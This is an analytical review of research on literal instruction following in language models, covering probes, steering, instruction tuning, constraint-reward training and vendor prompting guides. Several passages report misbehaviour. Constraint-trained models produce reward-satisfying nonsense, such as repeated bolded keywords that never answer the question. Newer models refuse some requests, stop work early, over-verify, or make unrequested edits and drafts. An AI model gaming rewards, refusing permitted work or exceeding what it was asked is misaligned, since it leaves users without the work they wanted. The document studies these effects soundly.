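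The wording control is weaker than it seems, because "flaws" and "weaknesses" are closely related to a language model, even though a program that counts words would treat them as unrelated. The probe could therefore have detected talk of criticism without detecting what the sender wanted. The version with hints is better evidence, though its tone control leaves some doubt, especially for Llama.

### Six models, and three that ignored the difference

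The probe scored 100 per cent on the main test in all six models, which came from four families. The models' replies varied much more. The table shows the share of replies that respected a sender's wish for recognition by not offering feedback, first without the intervention described below and then with it.

| Model | Normal replies | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
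| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The two models that did best, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral 7B, are small, so size doesn't explain the split. Some of the failures were mild. In one, the model said the project sounded exciting and offered to help with any feedback the sender needed. Someone proud of a birdhouse might not mind that, and Kwon doesn't claim that withholding feedback is always right.

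To test whether the information could affect replies, Kwon changed the activations while the model was writing:

new activations = old activations + c × (their average size) × (direction towards "wants recognition")

The direction came from the weights of a similar classifier, and c set the strength of the push. At layer 30 of Qwen2.5-3B, c = 0.5 raised the share of respectful replies from 65 to 82 per cent, and c = 1 raised it to 98 per cent. Higher values made the replies incoherent.

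As a check, Kwon also pushed the model in 48 random directions. Pushing it in the learned direction, towards "wants criticism" and away from "wants recognition", changed the number of replies with feedback by 14 out of 24. The most effective random direction changed it by 13. On Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 16 and 15. On each model, the learned direction had a larger effect than all 48 random ones, which would happen by luck only about one time in 50, but a random push could change the replies nearly as much.

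The push also reduced feedback that senders had asked for. Among people who wanted blunt comments, the share who got feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent in the other. Kwon argues that the direction doesn't simply turn feedback on or off, since it is almost at right angles to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. Even so, the push made the model treat every sender as having the same wish, including those who had said the opposite, instead of making it use the information it held about each one. The experiment shows that information of this kind can change a reply, but not that the model's own information about the sender was available for it to use.

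One result counts against the claim that the model has already inferred the writer's intention but isn't using it. If that were so, a reminder should help, but telling Qwen2.5-3B to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the share of respectful replies from 65 to 45 per cent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the reminder may have done no harm, but the share remained far below the 93 per cent reached when the prompt stated the intention.

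### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract some information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. The researcher trained the probe on labels they supplied, so it may rely on patterns in the activations that don't affect the reply.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe can read from a model's activations overlaps with the information the model uses to answer. They took a probe that detects whether a statement is true and used a second network to break the activations of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of separate features. Then they ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features were on both lists.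 Removing these shared features changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features only on the probe list and 1 per cent for random features.

Information that a probe can read may also be hard to use. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards in its replies. A probe of its activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time. But the most successful push along a learned direction corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards, and it made four of the 65 correct replies wrong.

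The mix of cases may inflate that probe's score. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that recognized only who had written each case would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time. Kwon tried to avoid the same problem by giving both messages identical endings.

### Whether these messages resemble over-specified instructions

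Most of these experiments don't test over-specified instructions. Someone who proudly shares a birdhouse has given no rule about how to do anything, so a model that criticizes it isn't obeying their words. It is more likely following a habit of being helpful. Pia and Lisa give too little detail rather than too much. The contradictory prompts in Gupta's study are the closest match, because a rule that defeats a stated purpose is a kind of contradiction.

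A closer test could use the same method on the pizza order. Every prompt would end with the same steps, including "round to the nearest whole number", but an earlier sentence would say either that nobody must go short or that the host would rather run out than have leftovers. A researcher would train a probe to distinguish the two versions and test it on new phrasings. If the model answered "5" to both versions while the probe could still distinguish them, that would be the first direct sign that a model can register the purpose behind a procedural instruction and still follow the instruction even when the two conflict.

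### What a literal reply says about understanding

Literal behaviour doesn't seem to prove that a model lacks the intended meaning, because a model may have that meaning and not use it. GPT-5.1 was less sure of Lisa but didn't ask her anything. Three models offered unwanted feedback on 35 to 43 per cent of messages, although a probe could detect in all three what the sender wanted.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the intended meaning acts against it 40 per cent of the time, and that a model without it always does. Someone who starts out thinking that either is equally likely, and then sees one literal reply, should put the chance that the model lacks the meaning at:

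1 ÷ (1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71

That is some evidence, but a long way from proof.

These studies don't establish the opposite conclusion, that literal models understand perfectly well and merely obey. A model may have no way to use information that researchers can read from its activations, and the study that looked most closely at model internals covered only small open models and messages without rules. Nobody has checked either possibility for GPT-5's answer of 12 to the phone question.

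## What instruction-tuning data teaches about instructions

Most of the experiments so far changed only the prompt, so they can show how a model treats a rule but not how it came to treat rules that way. To find that out, researchers have to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes too. Most studies that do this use small open models, because outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial ones from scratch.

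### Training on damaged instructions

Instruction-tuned models do far better than untuned ones on tasks they weren't trained on. By 2023, many researchers believed this was because the models had learned to follow task descriptions. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested that belief by damaging the instructions during training.

Researchers trained a 770-million-parameter model on more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. In one experiment, they cut each definition down to the list of permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", or deleted it if the task called for free text. In another, they kept the definitions and replaced the worked examples with ones whose answers had the right form but didn't fit the question.

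Neither change lowered scores much. Models trained on stripped definitions scored almost as well as models trained on full ones. Wrong examples made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and only a slight difference with 200. When Kung and Peng repeated the first experiment with LLaMA-7B, a larger model, accuracy on classification tasks was 56.6 per cent with stripped definitions and 59.2 per cent with full ones.

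Kung and Peng suspected that instruction tuning was mainly teaching models what an answer should look like. Before tuning, their model gave a permitted label only 27 per cent of the time on classification tasks and answered 13 per cent of them correctly. After training on a single item per task, it gave a permitted label 97 per cent of the time and answered 43 per cent correctly. A program that picked a permitted label at random scored 42.6 per cent. Nearly all of the early improvement could therefore have come from learning to give a permitted label, such as "yes" or "no", without learning which one was correct. With 200 items per task, the model answered 52 per cent correctly, so it did eventually learn more than the format.

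The design has a gap, though, because the models with stripped definitions still had two correct worked examples in each prompt, and the models with wrong examples still had the full definition. Either could have inferred the task from the intact part. The experiments show that a definition adds little when good examples accompany it, but they don't show that models ignore definitions.

Alpaca-7B, which was trained on a wide range of instructions generated by a larger model, did use the task definitions. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions without retraining the model, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and none with preference training, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

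If a model can do well on its training tasks without reading their descriptions closely, training gives it little reason to learn what the rules in a description are for. It might learn from "Reply with the number only" to give a bare number without learning when rounding would leave guests hungry. But a model that had learned only formats would be more likely to overlook the rounding rule than to follow it literally.

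### Words that belong to the templates

Developers built many early instruction-tuning sets by putting existing tasks into a few fixed templates. In FLAN, one of the best-known sets, words such as "question" and "hypothesis" therefore often recur in particular kinds of request. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested in *Superfluous Instruction* whether those words could mislead models trained on FLAN.

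They added a phrase that shouldn't change the answer, as in "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They made 80 versions by combining ten synonyms for "unrelated" with eight nouns common in the templates, so some versions forbade irrelevant summaries or extraneous hypotheses. A correct answer already follows such a rule, so any drop in accuracy it causes is interference. The table shows accuracy on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, first with the plain instruction and then with an added phrase that contained a template noun.

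| Model | MMLU, plain | MMLU, template nouns | BBH, plain | BBH, template nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters) | 47.1% | 45.8% | 33.7% | 26.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion) | 52.5% | 45.8% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) | 53.1% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 14.7% |

The largest model lost the most, whereas we would expect it to lose the least if rules simply competed with the problem for limited capacity. But it comes from a different base model than the other two, so size may not be the reason.

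Simply adding the phrase caused part of the loss. When its noun was "text", FLAN-UL2 scored 48.8 per cent on MMLU and 20.9 per cent on BBH. The choice of noun also mattered a great deal. FLAN-UL2's MMLU score fell by 35 points, to about 18 per cent, with "questions", but by only one point with "answers". Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so many of its replies with "questions" were probably not in an acceptable form.

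Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to the templates. That's plausible, but "answers" is also common in the templates and did almost no harm. The study compared the template nouns with only one other noun, "text", so unusual wording could explain part of the effect. A more direct test would be to retrain a model on templates that rarely use "questions" and check whether the drop disappears. All three models date from 2022 or 2023, and the result may not apply to current models, which were trained on much more varied instructions.

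### How training on checkable constraints works

Newer training methods add constraints to prompts deliberately. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives a detailed recipe:

1. A program takes an ordinary request from a public training set, such as a request for a recipe.
2. It adds between one and six constraints from a list of templates and fills in the blanks, so that "at most N sentences" might become "at most 25 sentences". A list of known conflicts prevents it from combining constraints that contradict each other.
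3. The model writes 16 replies to the prompt.
4. A short checking program for each constraint tests every reply. The reward is a weighted sum of the checks that the reply passes.
5. Training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and replies with below-average rewards less likely.

One of the paper's examples is a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Suppose four of the 16 replies manage this but make no sense, while the other 12 are good recipes that repeat "the". The first four earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The nonsense becomes more likely because its reward is 0.75 above average, and the good recipes become less likely because theirs is 0.25 below. If all 16 replies passed, they would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, however much the recipes differed in quality.

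The score doesn't measure whether anyone could cook from the recipe or whether the constraint has a point. Usually it has none, because a program picked it at random. A model trained on 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts gets a lot of practice at obeying arbitrary rules, and no reward for noticing that a rule defeats the request.

This kind of training may change a model's priorities more than its abilities. *VerIF* reports that two models scored over 20 per cent higher on IFEval, the standard set of checkable constraints, when they had 64 attempts at each prompt and needed only one success. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, but the models could already write a compliant reply often. Reinforcement learning can then make that reply the usual one.

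### Does the habit spread to new constraints?

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduces IFBench, a benchmark that tests whether models trained on some constraints also obey others, which the reward hypothesis requires them to do. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 constraints that don't appear in IFEval or in the training prompts, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. In mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80 on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 on IFBench.

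The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model that had already been through instruction tuning and preference training:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training with an added quality reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The 19-point rise on IFBench is good evidence that the habit extends to new constraints, since the model had never trained on the ones in that benchmark. But every constraint in IFBench concerns the form of the reply, and a program can check it. The study didn't test whether the model also became more literal about rules of method, such as a rounding step.

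Other results suggest that some of the learning was narrow. Models tested on a range of numbers they hadn't trained on did consistently worse than models that had trained on that range. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. In a separate comparison on identical prompts, reinforcement learning beat training on preference pairs by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench.

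The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality in which a judge model compares its replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, fell by more than a third. These requests have no added constraints, so obeying an awkward rule can't explain the fall. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 84.3 to 83.2 per cent, which suggests that the model could still reason but wrote less useful replies.

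The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate replies to the constrained prompts without showing it the constraints. It rated the model's replies from before the training higher. This comparison is less fair, because a recipe with no repeated words will look odd to a judge that doesn't know about the constraint.

In a clearer failure, the trained model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and told to write at least 972 words with certain keywords and six highlighted sections. It printed the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the question.

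The added quality reward in the last row of the table was an attempt to prevent this. A separate reward model rated each reply that had passed at least one check. A high rating added 1 to the reward and a low one took away 0.5. For a prompt with a single constraint, the possible rewards are:

- 2 for a good reply that meets the constraint;
- 0.5 for a poor reply that meets it;
- 0 for any reply that breaks it.

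Under this reward, a useless reply that follows the rule still scores higher than an excellent reply that breaks it. The reward therefore encourages models to follow the rule and answer well, but it doesn't teach them to set aside a rule that defeats the request. Training with it restored most of the lost answer quality but eliminated about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Some of that loss may be due to the shorter run, which lasted 1,100 steps instead of the usual 2,000 or so.

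The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B to meet constraints without any earlier post-training. It reached 53.7 on IFBench, higher than the Tülu model, but scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K. They attribute the low scores to the missing training stages. Still, a model can evidently become good at meeting constraints while remaining bad at the tasks people attach them to.

### Training that rewards only the right answer

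Training for mathematical reasoning usually rewards only a correct final answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects instruction following. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems with one to three checkable constraints each, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7 per cent of the problems.

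Fu and colleagues also trained models themselves, which gives better evidence about causes. They started from four small Qwen2.5 models. Some runs used 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, others used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and others used both in sequence. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model met every constraint.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
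|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Worked solutions | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

All four models started with low compliance, and it fell further in all 12 runs, but the drop was large only for Qwen2.5-7B. The number of problems on which that model met every constraint fell from 67 to between 32 and 44, while its average accuracy in mathematics rose from 13.6 per cent to between 23 and 33 per cent. The other three models lost between two and nine problems out of 420. Each model's three runs are also compared with the same starting score, so if that score was high by chance, all three would look like losses.

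Reminders recovered some of the lost compliance in reasoning models that had already been trained. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the reply, Qwen3-32B met all of them on 59.3 per cent of problems, up from 43.8. The model probably loses track of the constraints during long reasoning, since a reminder shouldn't have helped this much if training had taught it that constraints don't matter. A result from another small model fits this explanation. Further training with replies capped at about 1,000 tokens led to 19 per cent compliance, against 14 per cent with a cap of about 8,000. The shorter cap also cut mathematical accuracy from 40 to 29 per cent.

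With the reminder, the models also solved fewer problems, which looks like interference. Qwen3-32B fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B fell from 51.9 to 30.0 per cent.

Fu and colleagues see a general trade-off between intelligence and obedience, but some of their evidence for it is weaker than it appears. They note that models seldom both solved a problem and met its constraints, and more often did just one of the two. That would happen even if the two were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models in this analysis, solved 36 per cent of the problems and met the constraints on 22 per cent. By chance alone, it would do both on about 8 per cent of the problems, only solve the problem on 28 per cent, and only meet the constraints on 14 per cent.

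The training runs suggest that models become somewhat less attentive to formatting rules when reward depends only on the answer. But they can't show how such training affects a model's response to a rule that leads to a wrong answer. If the training problems had included misguided rounding rules, the same reward would have favoured models that ignored them.

### What a comparison of finished models can add

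Qi and colleagues made a broader comparison using SustainScore, which measures how many previously solved problems a model still solves when harmless constraints are added. They tested Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems after training on direct answers, on long reasoning examples, or through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows each model's SustainScore and how many instructions it followed on IFEval.

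| Model size | Measure | Direct answers | Long reasoning examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | SustainScore | 65.3 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| | IFEval | 53.8 | 49.9 | 29.0 |
| 14 billion | SustainScore | 90.3 | 88.8 | 92.1 |
| | IFEval | 86.7 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| 32 billion | SustainScore | 92.8 | 92.2 | 95.8 |
| | IFEval | 87.4 | 82.4 | 52.8 |

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more robust to constraints and that long reasoning examples make them more fragile. The supposed fragility amounts to at most 1.5 points in the table, but it is larger elsewhere. The model trained on long examples scored six points below its direct-answer counterpart at 7 billion parameters and 12 points below in the Llama family.

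The IFEval scores suggest that reinforcement learning may have succeeded by making models ignore constraints, which then couldn't distract them. At 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, where SustainScore rose by 6.3 and 3.0 points over direct answers, the models followed far fewer instructions. Results from Fu and colleagues fit this explanation. In their test, the same 32-billion-parameter model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, met every constraint on only 15.5 per cent of problems and solved slightly more problems with constraints than without.

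The 14-billion-parameter models are an exception. Nvidia made its reinforcement-learning model by further training DeepSeek's long-reasoning model in the neighbouring column, so this pair comes closest to a before-and-after test. SustainScore rose from 88.8 to 92.1, while IFEval stayed about the same. A difference this large would appear by chance roughly three times in a hundred, so reinforcement learning may have helped.

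In general, though, these are finished models from different developers, with different data and sometimes different starting points. Each model's score also covers only the problems that model had solved. At 1.5 billion parameters, the direct-answer and long-reasoning models have nearly identical SustainScores, but the first had solved 33 per cent of the problems and the second 62 per cent. Multiplying these percentages by the SustainScores shows that the models kept about 22 and 40 per cent of the full set, so a user with a list of constraints would be much better off with the second.

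### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want models to do more than obey the words of a prompt. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must increasingly "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds guidance on using context to work out what people want. The revision also drops much of the detailed advice on style, which makes OpenAI's own instructions less prescriptive.

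For the pizza order, the new text seems to favour a reply that points out the problem. Mowshowitz summarizes it as saying that a model should cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with users who might not stand by their request on reflection. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. This matters if OpenAI trains models on examples like these, because a model could learn from easy cases to put intent first and still fail to handle cases where a clear rule conflicts with a clear purpose.

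Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. Under both, models should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Neither document shows which approach produces models that handle misguided rules better, because both describe intended behaviour.

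*OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them learn the Spec's principles.

*SpecEval* (2025), which predates the revision, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published specifications, with each developer's models acting as judges. It also found gaps in compliance, of up to 20 per cent. OpenAI has described a similar method for its own tests, in which GPT-5 Thinking grades replies against the Spec and people check the grading criteria on sample replies. An overall compliance score wouldn't show how a model handles rules that defeat their own purpose. The test would need to include enough such rules and report their results separately.

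### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the share of superfluous instructions in a model's training data and then measured how literally it followed instructions. DiSorbo and colleagues came closest. They retrained models on human decisions, which made the models more likely to grant exceptions, but they didn't vary how often rules were pointless.

An experiment could start with one model and one set of requests, and add unnecessary rules to 0, 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the prompts. Some rules would be harmless, while others would defeat the request's stated purpose. Each set with added rules would have two versions. Training would always reward replies that follow the rule in one version, and would reward them in the other except where following the rule defeats the purpose.

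The researchers would then test every model on rules unlike those in its training. They would count answers based on a literal reading of problems like the pizza order, and use harmless rules to measure interference. They would also need rules that matter, such as a number-only format for an ordering system, to identify models that had learned to ignore every rule.

If rewards for compliance cause literal following, models in the always-follow version should become more literal as the share of superfluous rules rises. If models instead reason about writers, the same increase might make them less literal, because they would learn that people often add rules without a good reason. Literal answers increasing only in the always-follow version would show that the effect depends on how training treats superfluous rules, not just on how often they appear.

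A small laboratory could run this experiment. Four shares and two versions make seven training sets, since the set without added rules needs only one version. The constraint-training runs in the IFBench paper took about a day each on eight GPUs. At that rate, one eight-GPU machine could train all seven models three times in about three weeks.

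## Evidence from deployed models and coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI see what happens when customers move old prompts to a new model, and several of their prompting guides for developers warn that detailed instructions can now do harm. Two research groups have also measured how instruction files affect coding agents and what goes wrong in ordinary conversations with Claude.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers

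In 2025, Anthropic described its Claude 4 models as trained to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones. Customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of previous models might now have to ask for it. Anthropic's current general guide lists "literal instruction following" as a trait of two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The entries for their successors, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, don't mention it, but they cover only differences from earlier models, so an unchanged trait wouldn't appear.

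For the more capable Claude Fable 5, Anthropic warned about the instructions rather than the model. Many developers give their agents skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of job. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. Anthropic also shortened its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for more advanced models.

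OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that old prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help. With GPT-5.5, this can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution or lead to "overly mechanical answers". For example, the guide advises against a prompt that dictates seven steps in order, starting with inspecting A and then B and ending with explaining the whole process to the user. It recommends that developers instead describe the result, such as a resolved customer complaint, and what counts as success. It also recommends keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions.

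OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its predecessors and more sensitive to instructions in skills and other files. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make the model stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files.

The guides for the newest models support only part of this advice. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still tells developers to specify the outcome and to revisit old lines such as "be concise", but, like the GPT-6 guide, it doesn't repeat the warning about over-specified process. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on instructions written for earlier models, so Anthropic still thinks old prompts need attention. Its general guide also says that developers should test advice about one model before applying it to another. The recommendation to review old instructions therefore stands for both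 companies, but the stronger claim, that prescribing a process makes answers worse, is best limited to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Both companies see far more use of their models than any university laboratory could, and their warnings agree with Khan's prediction that the best prompts will get simpler as models improve. But neither company gives an error rate for prescriptive prompts or compares answers with and without them. "Overly mechanical" might mean that GPT-5.5 followed a step that defeated the task, or only that its replies sounded stiff. Both companies also have a commercial interest in presenting each new model as needing less help than the last.

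### Rules written for an earlier model

The guides are more informative about particular instructions that have aged badly:

| Old instruction | Why developers added it | What can happen on a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid lists, headers and bold text | Earlier Claude models used too much formatting | Fable 5.1 leaves out structure that the content needs |
| Save all findings for the final reply | Some earlier models gave constant updates | Fable 5.1, which already gives fewer updates, may work for minutes in silence |
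| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Earlier models used the tool too rarely | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 use it too often |
| Explain your internal reasoning in the reply | Developers wanted to see how the model worked | Fable 5 may refuse the request |

A model can drop a useful list to obey the formatting rule without any change in how literally it reads instructions. This behavior looks like a good case of literal following because the rule is meant to make replies readable, and dropping a useful list follows its wording at the expense of that purpose.

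Suppose lists would suit 30 of every 100 replies. An older model uses them in 60, and a rule against lists halves that to 30, the right number. A newer model uses lists in 30 replies without being told. If it follows the rule to the same degree, it uses them in only 15, and half of the replies that need a list don't get one.

A developer could tell these explanations apart by running both models with and without the rule. If the rule removes the same share of lists from each, the new model's defaults are enough to explain the problem. If it removes half of the old model's lists and nearly all of the new one's, the new model follows the rule more strictly. The guides don't include such a comparison.

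Anthropic's explanation for Fable 5.1 is that its defaults changed. *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, the Chinese edition of its prompting guide, says that earlier models overused bullets and bold text in chat, while Fable 5.1 leans toward underusing them. Anthropic therefore advises developers to remove rules against formatting or replace them with a rule about when each format is appropriate. Even so, it says in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* that it expects prompts written for Fable 5 to work well on the newer model without changes.

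Anthropic seems to have followed its own advice. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the system prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using a public collection of leaked prompts. The older prompt barred bullets and numbered lists from Claude's reports and explanations unless the person asked for them. The newer one allows lists whenever the content is complex enough for them to help. It also explains why Claude should avoid formatting in personal chats, where it makes the conversation feel too formal.

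Both explanations probably apply to the tool instruction. Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than previous models, which suggests greater obedience. In its advice on Opus 4.6, it adds that the model is now likely to use tools that earlier models neglected when they are appropriate, which suggests better defaults. It recommends replacing the capital letters with a plain "Use this tool when...".

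Excessive checking by itself also isn't evidence that a model is following instructions literally. Anthropic lists "over-verification" among the ways Opus 5 differs from earlier Opus models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra may run broader tests than a small coding task requires. An old instruction to double-check everything could make this worse, but a model that already checks too much would still do so after the developer deleted the instruction.

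The rule about explaining internal reasoning causes problems in a different way. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Fable 5, and one of them is meant to stop people from extracting the model's reasoning. An instruction to write that reasoning into the reply can trigger that classifier and cause the request to be declined. Developers can have declined requests passed to Opus 4.8, so an old prompt may produce worse answers because a less capable model is writing them.

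Starting with GPT-6.2, one of OpenAI's APIs puts a developer's top-level instructions after the rest of the input. Repeating rules at the end of a prompt improved compliance in some of the earlier experiments, so GPT-6.2 might follow the same instructions more closely just because they now come last.

### "Can you suggest some changes?"

Anthropic's clearest example of a literal reading is a short request with no rules. When a user asks, "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude sometimes only lists suggestions when the user wanted it to edit the code. Anthropic gave this example for Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and its current guide uses it for "Claude's latest models". Anthropic recommends writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead.

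It's hard to say that Claude is wrong here, because the words do ask for suggestions and some users want only suggestions. Unwanted edits can also be more trouble than unwanted suggestions, since the user may have to undo changes to their files instead of just sending one more message. The better reading evidently depends on the product, as Anthropic offers developers one system prompt that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it wait for a clear instruction.

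In a sample prompt in its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells the model to treat "can you..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, and not to stop after acknowledging that it can. A model that only answers "yes" to "Can you fix this?" has read the question literally and missed the request. Some of these pauses may instead be caution. OpenAI doesn't attribute them to literal reading, and it says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification when it isn't sure what the user wants.

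Newer models also make the opposite mistake of doing more than they were asked. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for. Anthropic suggests telling it that a user who is describing a problem or thinking aloud wants an assessment, not a fix. Fable 5.1 sometimes repairs nearby code or adds more tests than a change needs.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends an instruction of more than a hundred words about what to leave out. Part of it tells the model to resolve ambiguity by choosing the reading that the wording and surrounding code most directly support. Anthropic reports that this detailed instruction considerably reduced unrequested additions without measurably changing the task success rate. This is one of the few results in the guides that comes from a stated comparison.

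### Requests for more detail in the same guides

The guides that warn against old rules also recommend explicit instructions. Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the company works, and says that more precise explanations bring better results. It recommends showing a prompt to a colleague with little background on the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will also confuse Claude.

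Anthropic also recommends giving reasons for instructions. A developer should explain that speech software will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, rather than write "NEVER use ellipses". Claude can then generalize, perhaps by avoiding other symbols that are hard to read aloud. For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests stating the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do.

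If reasons help as much as Anthropic believes, that is weak evidence for the cooperative-reader hypothesis over the one about checkable rewards. It is weak because a reason also adds information about the task, which any competent reader could use, however literally they took the rule.

OpenAI also recommends detailed instructions, especially for programming. For GPT-5.5, it advises developers to be explicit about code reuse, the tests they expect, what would make the work acceptable, and when the agent should ask for help. For GPT-6.2, it advises them to describe their code conventions and any typography that matters.

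Most of this advice is that developers should say plenty about the result, the limits and the background, and less about the method. A developer who applied it to the pizza prompt would keep "three slices each", explain that an ordering system needs a bare number, and delete the rounding step.

It doesn't follow that prompts should be short. Anthropic says that "a short brevity instruction" controls Fable 5's wordiness as effectively as listing specific habits to avoid, but its sample instruction is about 90 words long. OpenAI discourages unnecessary absolute rules for GPT-5.5, yet one of its sample prompts for that model begins "You must always start with an intermediary update". A product that displays progress updates may really need that rule. Developers still have to judge which rules are necessary, and the guides give them limited help.

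### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers often keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, stored with the code. It might describe how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which style to use. More than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help.

They used the 300 programming tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects without such files, and a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had committed one. The developers' files averaged 641 words. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that an agent had generated by the recommended method. It also attempted each new task once with the developers'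 file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

| Comparison | Average difference in tasks solved | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file against no file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Generated file against no file, new tasks | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against no file, new tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against generated file, new tasks | +4.4 points | 0.038 |

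The difference in the last row comes from combining the two above it. Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as 7 per cent, which may be a relative figure.

Neither kind of file clearly changed how many tasks the agents solved, but the results don't rule out modest effects. Working back from the probabilities gives a plausible range for the developers' files from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. For the generated files on the same tasks, the range is from a loss of about six points to a gain of about two.

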